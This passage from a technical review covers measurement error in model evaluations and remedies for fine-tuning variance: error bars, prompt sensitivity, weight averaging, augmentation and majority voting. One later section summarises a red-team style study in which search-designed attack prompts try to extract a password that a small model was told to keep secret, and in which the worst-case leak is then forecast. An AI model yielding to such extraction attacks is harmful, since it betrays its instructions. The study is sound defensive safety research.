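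Adding questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from other choices, such as the prompt. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 40 points across questions and 3 points across prompts. With *N* questions and one prompt, the standard error is √(40²/*N* + 3²), which is 5 points for 100 questions and 3.0 for 10,000. A team that ignored the variation between prompts would report 4 and 0.4. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that left out such choices were 53 to 70% too small in tests of safety and political ideology, and that the intervals became less trustworthy as the number of items grew.

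The main source of variation differed between tests. In the safety test, 73% of the variance in the overall score came from the choice of models that judged the answers and from their interactions with items and prompts. On MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% came from differences between questions and less than 3% from prompts. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies every factor, then devoting the budget to the factor that contributes the most variance. Doing this for MMLU roughly halved the error at the larger budgets.

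The sources of variation to include in an error bar depend on the claim being made. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical models that estimate both kinds of accuracy and the difficulty of each question. A company that has already picked its model can leave variation between training runs out of its error bar, but researchers who recommend a training method need to include it.

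### Estimating scores over many prompts

Testing a model with every plausible prompt takes a lot of computation. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 100 prompt templates would require 1.4 million answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, which estimates the full range of scores from a small fraction of those answers.

The simplest version gives each template *i* a number *θ*ᵢ for how well it works and each question *j* a number *β*ⱼ for how hard it is. The chance of a correct answer is then

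1/(1 + e^(−(*θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ))).

With *θ* = 1, for example, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with *β* = 0 and a 27% chance with *β* = 2. PromptEval tests a sample of template-question pairs spread evenly over templates and questions, estimates *θ* and *β* from the answers, and uses them to predict the results for the untested pairs. Better versions also use features of the template, such as its wording or punctuation, to estimate *θ*.

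PromptEval accurately estimated how MMLU scores were distributed across 100 prompt templates, using about as many answers as running the full test with two templates. A developer can use the median as typical performance and the 5th percentile as what someone with little skill at writing prompts might get. Estimating the extremes takes more answers than estimating the median. The estimates apply only to the templates in the set, which may not resemble what users write.

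When Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 models with all 100 templates, the averages over all MMLU subjects varied little. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart.

The formula has no interaction between template and question, so a better template raises the estimated chance of a correct answer on every question. PromptEval can therefore estimate average scores, but it doesn't show which questions the model gets wrong under which wording. As described earlier, Hua and colleagues found that the questions a model gets wrong can often change even when its average score is steady. PromptEval would also save little compute in a study of many training runs, because much of the compute goes into training the models.

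### What to report

Someone who reads about a fine-tuning method should be able to tell how steady its results are. The following details would usually be enough:

- the number of runs, and what differed between them (for instance, whether they all started from the same pretrained weights);
- the input conditions, with the number of questions in each and any groups of related questions;
- the mean and standard deviation across runs for each condition, with a separate error bar for the choice of questions;
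- the lowest score of any run under any condition, or every score if there are only a few;
- the share of inputs on which two runs agree, and the share on which both are right.

If the model samples its answers, pass^k also measures how often repeated attempts all succeed. For the erratic case above, a report would give means of 88, 78 and 68% for the three conditions and standard deviations of 2, 14 and 13 points. It would also state that the lowest score was 60%, from the run that did best on ordinary questions, and that a lower score is quite possible because there were only three runs.

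## What reduces the variation or makes failures predictable?

Developers can change how they fine-tune a model, add training examples, or combine several models or prompts. They can also accept that the model will sometimes fail and try to forecast its worst failures. A remedy may raise the average score, narrow the spread of scores, or both, but many experiments measured only the average.

### Training the output layer first

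A classifier such as BERT starts fine-tuning with a random output layer on top of pretrained features, the numbers that represent each input inside the model. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue that this random start damages the features, an effect they call feature distortion. While the output layer is still wrong, training also changes the features to compensate, but mainly for inputs that resemble the training examples. The output layer ends up fitting the changed features, so it works badly on unfamiliar inputs, whose features have changed less.

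An invented model with three weights shows the effect. It predicts *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂), where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the features' weights and *v* is the output layer. The right answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂. Pretraining has already set *b*₁ and *b*₂ to 1, so the model only needs *v* = 1. But every training example has *x*₂ = 0, which means that training never changes *b*₂. It changes *v* and *b*₁ together until *vb*₁ = 1. If the steps are very small, *v*² − *b*₁² stays constant, which gives these results:

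| Starting *v* | Final *v* | Final *b*₁ | Prediction for (1, 0), right answer 1 | Prediction for (0, 1), right answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Any, with *v* trained first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As in the earlier two-feature example, every run fits the training data, and the starting weights determine the error on other inputs. Training *v* alone first brings it to 1 from any start. No error then remains, so training all the weights afterwards changes nothing. In this example, training in this order removes both the average error and its variation between runs.

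Kumar and colleagues tested the remedy on image classifiers, using ten out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets:

| What they trained | Mean ID accuracy | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Only the output layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The output layer first, then all the weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On one dataset, training the output layer first reduced the change in the features by a factor of about 20. Training for too long doesn't explain the low OOD accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. Even choosing the learning rate and stopping point using the OOD tests themselves raised its mean OOD accuracy only to 61.3%. But these results depend on good pretrained features and a large shift. On two test sets that closely copied the original data, ordinary fine-tuning did better than training only the output layer.

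The evidence about the spread is weaker. On the six test sets with three runs per method, training the output layer first gave a narrower confidence interval than ordinary fine-tuning on five and a wider one on the sixth. On satellite images from Africa and Europe, the interval shrank from ±3.5 to ±1.3 points. The narrower intervals agree with the invented example, but three runs are too few to measure a spread well.

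*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the explanation to language classifiers, including those trained with LoRA. Training the output layer first makes its weights larger and more accurate, and both effects reduce later changes to the features. A chatbot keeps its pretrained output layer, so it has no random layer to cause this damage, and training that layer first is less useful.

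### Mixing the original and fine-tuned weights

Models can also lose effective robustness gradually during fine-tuning. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) measured the accuracy of pretrained image classifiers after each pass through the fine-tuning data. Partway through, the classifiers did better OOD than expected from their ID accuracy. At their peak, they correctly classified 10% of the images that every model in the comparison group got wrong. By the end of fine-tuning, this advantage had usually disappeared, though some remained on certain datasets.

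Stopping fine-tuning when effective robustness peaks isn't a good remedy, because OOD accuracy was still rising after that point, though more slowly than expected from ID accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness high in models with high ID accuracy, and none worked.

Wortsman and colleagues then had more success by averaging weights. If *w*₀ is a weight in the original model and *w*₁ is the same weight after fine-tuning, the mixed model uses

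*w* = *δw*₀ + (1 − *δ*)*w*₁,

with *δ* between 0 and 1. The mixture costs no more to run than either model. It does require an original model that can already attempt the task, which rules out a BERT classifier with a new output layer.

The benefit of mixing a fine-tuned model with the original depends on how good the original is. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), an equal mixture improved results for every fine-tuning method on a collection of drawings and photographs, where the original model was already strong. On pictures from wildlife cameras, where the original model was weak, the fine-tuned models did better without mixing. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), an equal mixture raised the accuracy of a model fine-tuned to recognise birds from 71.6% to 82.3%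 on a held-out collection of birds, on one measure, while accuracy on the target collection stayed at about 91%.

Mixing two models can also fail to beat the better one. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) reports that on a Turkish speech recognition test, the two models had word error rates of 7.95% and 9.18%, and their mixture had a rate of 8.71%.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing model weights after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, on competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning that started from the mixed weights also reached higher single-attempt accuracy with less data. But a higher pass@k doesn't mean steadier answers, because pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct, can fall at the same time.

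None of these figures measures the spread between seeds. Mixing brings the runs' weights closer together because it moves every run back towards the same original model. With *δ* = 0.5, the distance between two runs' weights halves, though the differences between their answers may not shrink in proportion.

Teams can also average the weights of several fine-tuned runs. This works best when the runs lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. Averaging two BERT runs from the separate clusters that Juneja and colleagues found would probably produce a model with a higher error on MNLI than either run alone. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) avoids this problem by reweighting the changes that fine-tuning made to a single image model, which raised average accuracy both in-distribution and on five kinds of distribution shift.

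### Examples that separate competing rules

The shortcuts that HANS tests usually give the right answer on MNLI, so a developer can add training examples where they fail. McCoy and colleagues added examples built from the HANS templates to BERT's training data. BERT learned to handle these examples and also improved on some kinds of sentence that the added data did not include.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tried a less direct method, swapping the subject and object in sentences from MNLI itself. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair "non-entailment". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training set and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each amount.

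Adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, raised mean accuracy on HANS's subject-object swaps from 19% to 100% and left MNLI accuracy at 84%. Accuracy on the swaps must also have varied far less between runs, because if the mean of 15 runs rounds to 100%, the worst run scored at least 92%. Without the added pairs, runs had ranged from 0% to 66%.

BERT also improved on some sentences that the added pairs didn't cover. The table compares its scores without added pairs and with 1,215 of them. The last column, calculated from the others, averages the scores for cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and cases where it gives the right one. Guessing would score 50%.

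| HANS sentences | Shortcut wrong | Shortcut right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a prepositional phrase | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
| With a relative clause | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| With "and" (lexical overlap) | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 73.5% |
| Passives | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |
| All subsequence pairs | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 52% → 54% |
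| All constituent pairs | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 56% → 57.5% |

The average matters because a model that answered "non-entailment" more often would improve in the first column and get worse in the second. That shift accounts for most of the change on subsequence pairs. On prepositional phrases and relative clauses, BERT became better at telling entailment from non-entailment, but on passives it became worse than guessing.

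Min and colleagues consider two explanations for BERT's original failure. BERT may never have learned the relevant grammar in pretraining, or it may have learned the grammar but seen too few MNLI examples that required it. The second explanation better fits the improvement on prepositional phrases, because a few hundred swapped sentences could hardly have taught BERT how those phrases work. The first may apply to passives. Adding MNLI sentences with scrambled words and random labels brought no improvement, so the added examples had to show how word order affects the answer.

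For the wider categories, Min and colleagues plot each run only as a dot and give no standard deviation. The mean clearly improves, but the effect on the spread is hard to judge outside the swaps.

### Combining several runs

A team that has trained several models can let them vote. This removes errors that only a few runs make. The table gives the chance that most runs are right on a question, if each run has the same chance of being right and the runs err independently:

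| One run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Voting among runs makes answers steadier, even when it makes them less accurate. The 100 BERT runs averaged 19% on subject-object swaps. A majority vote among them could be right on at most 38% of these pairs, because being right on more would require a higher average. The result would no longer depend on a single seed, but it would still be worse than guessing. On passives, where every run scored between 0% and 4%, voting would hardly help.

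The same limit applies to ordinary inputs. All 100 runs were wrong on 526 of MNLI's 9,815 development examples, so no vote among them could score above 94.6%. Sellam and colleagues found that models from different pretraining runs agree less often on the difficult HANS pairs, so combining such models should help more, though it takes much more computation.

### Steadier answers across prompt formats

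A model's answers can also be combined across prompts. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other remedies on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts varied in features such as capital letters, spacing and answer-option labels. For each task, the spread was the best accuracy minus the worst over ten formats. The table compares three remedies with a plain prompt containing two solved examples.

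| Remedy | Accuracy | Spread across formats |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | Higher for all eight models | Clearly lower for six models |
| Averaging the probabilities from several formats | Lower | Clearly lower for four models |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA on varied formats | Much higher | Lower for one model, higher for one, no clear difference for six |

Batch Calibration corrects a model's tendency to favor one label. For each label, it takes the log-probability on each question and subtracts the label's mean log-probability over a batch of questions. Suppose a model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on four questions. It would answer "yes" to all four, but after correction it answers "no" to the last two. This helps if the prompt's format made "yes" too likely, but it makes the last two answers wrong if the correct answer to every question is "yes".

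Averaging probabilities lowered accuracy because one bad format could pull down the average. Fine-tuning on varied formats helped the models learn the tasks but did little to make them less sensitive to format. Adding a penalty for giving different answers under different formats lowered accuracy and widened the spread across formats, compared with fine-tuning without it.

Seleznyov and colleagues then changed the test conditions. When one label made up 90% of the examples, Batch Calibration lost the most, as the four-question example would suggest. When they fine-tuned the models on data from another source, accuracy fell below that of the plain prompt. New combinations of familiar format features made little difference to the fine-tuned models, but fine-tuning had not made those models much steadier to begin with.

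Changing how the model answers sometimes helped more than any of these remedies. When the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 wrote its answer and a program looked for an exact match, the standard deviation of its accuracy across formats averaged 16 points. When the researchers took the most probable option instead, the standard deviation fell to 1.5 points and median accuracy rose from 55% to 66%. This fits Hua and colleagues' results on rigid grading.

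Larger models varied less to begin with. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. On some tasks, though, the spread for the two larger models reached 8 to 10 points. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced their average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points and barely changed accuracy. Voting works better than averaging here because a single bad format gets only one vote.

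Varied prompts may have more effect as part of a much larger training programme. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models whose accuracy changed by up to 15 points with the wording of the prompt. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA varied the wording of 75% of the prompts in one part of the training data and used standard wording in the rest. Variation across prompts roughly halved on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. NVIDIA measured the spread directly, but the model had so much other training that the result is hard to compare with Seleznyov and colleagues' small LoRA runs.

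General instruction tuning does not reliably reduce sensitivity to prompts. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which it raised average performance but left most of the sensitivity in place. By contrast, Xie, Liang and colleagues found in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* that higher average performance goes with lower variance across 132,000 prompt variants. This may be partly because accuracy near 100% leaves little room for variation.

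### Forecasting the worst failure

A company can test a model on thousands of prompts but may receive billions of prompts after release. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) fine-tuned models so that a small test better predicts the worst failure among many more inputs.

They started from a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025. It gives each prompt a risk score

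*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability of a bad answer. A tester can calculate this score even if the model never actually fails in the test. The method then fits a straight line to the highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, and extends the line to rarer prompts. In this invented example, the score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer:

| Share of prompts with a higher score | *ψ* | Probability of a bad answer |
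|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (measured) | −3.0 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.5 | 0.000005 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 0.066 |

The forecast can be far too low if users send a rare but dangerous kind of prompt that the test sample lacks. No forecasting method can recover the missing information from the sample alone, so Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test sample and a simulated deployment, and used the forecast's error as the training loss. They also blocked training signals that would raise a risk score. In an earlier trial without this block, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a bad answer rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

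The paper's main language experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, which was told never to reveal a password. Each test sample had 44 prompts, and each simulated deployment had 891. About three prompts in a thousand contained an attack designed by computer search, so most test samples had none. Training used 33 passwords, and testing used seven others.

In a second version, they made the two sets differ on purpose. The sample contained only the mildest kind of prompt, and the deployment contained four other kinds, including the designed attacks. The original model's forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases (seven held-out passwords for each of ten seeds). The table gives the forecast's mean squared error, measured in powers of ten.

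| | Same mixture of prompts | Different kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.08 | 13.83 |
| Original model, with the forecast adjusted afterwards | 0.739 | 1.184 |
| Model trained for better forecasts | 0.070 | 0.455 |

With different kinds of prompt, the original forecast was typically off by a factor of about 5,000, and training reduced this to about 5. Squared error improved about 60-fold on average in both versions. Adjusting the original forecast with results from the 33 training passwords also removed most of the error, but it left the model as likely to leak the password as before.

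Training for better forecasts also lowered the highest probability of a leak, by about 40 orders of magnitude when the prompt mixture stayed the same and 21 when the kinds of prompt differed. With the same mixture, ordinary safety training lowered it by about as much but improved the forecast less than sixfold, so a safer model is not always more predictable. In a separate experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps, training for better forecasts reduced the forecast error 14-fold, and training for reward alone reduced it by as much.

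The size of the improvement varied widely between seeds. In a harder version of the password game, all ten seeds improved, by factors ranging from 49 to 1,801.

Forecasting was harder with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven untrained models, by factors of 5 to 246 at each model's worst deployment size, with no clear trend by model size. After a first attempt to train on these prompts, most of the models' answers were strings of asterisks. A gentler method, which kept risk scores closer to their original values, improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts and reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2. Models trained this way answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

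### Shifts that nobody has foreseen

Most of these remedies depend on someone anticipating the shift. Schwarzer and Niekum trained on samples of the same kinds of prompts they later used for deployment, and they point out that this doesn't test an unforeseen shift. Min and colleagues added swapped sentences because they already knew BERT failed on them.

In weight averaging, too, researchers often use the final tests to choose *δ*. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which describes a model for finding fashion products, chose its mixture using the evaluation benchmarks and calls this standard practice. Choosing a single number leaves little room to overfit those benchmarks, but the best mixture for one shift can be wrong for another, as the results on drawings and wildlife pictures showed.

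Training the output layer first is a partial exception. Kumar and colleagues chose their settings using only ID data, so the method needs no examples of the new inputs. But it depends on the pretrained features suiting those inputs, which researchers can't confirm from ID scores.

A team can at least set aside test data for one kind of change it expects, and not use that data to make decisions about the model. The developers of the Turkish speech recogniser reported results on one outside test set but did not use them to choose a model, so they could still use that set to measure how the chosen model handled unfamiliar recordings. Because success on one out-of-distribution (OOD) test poorly predicts success on another, a team would need several such tests, each with a different kind of change.
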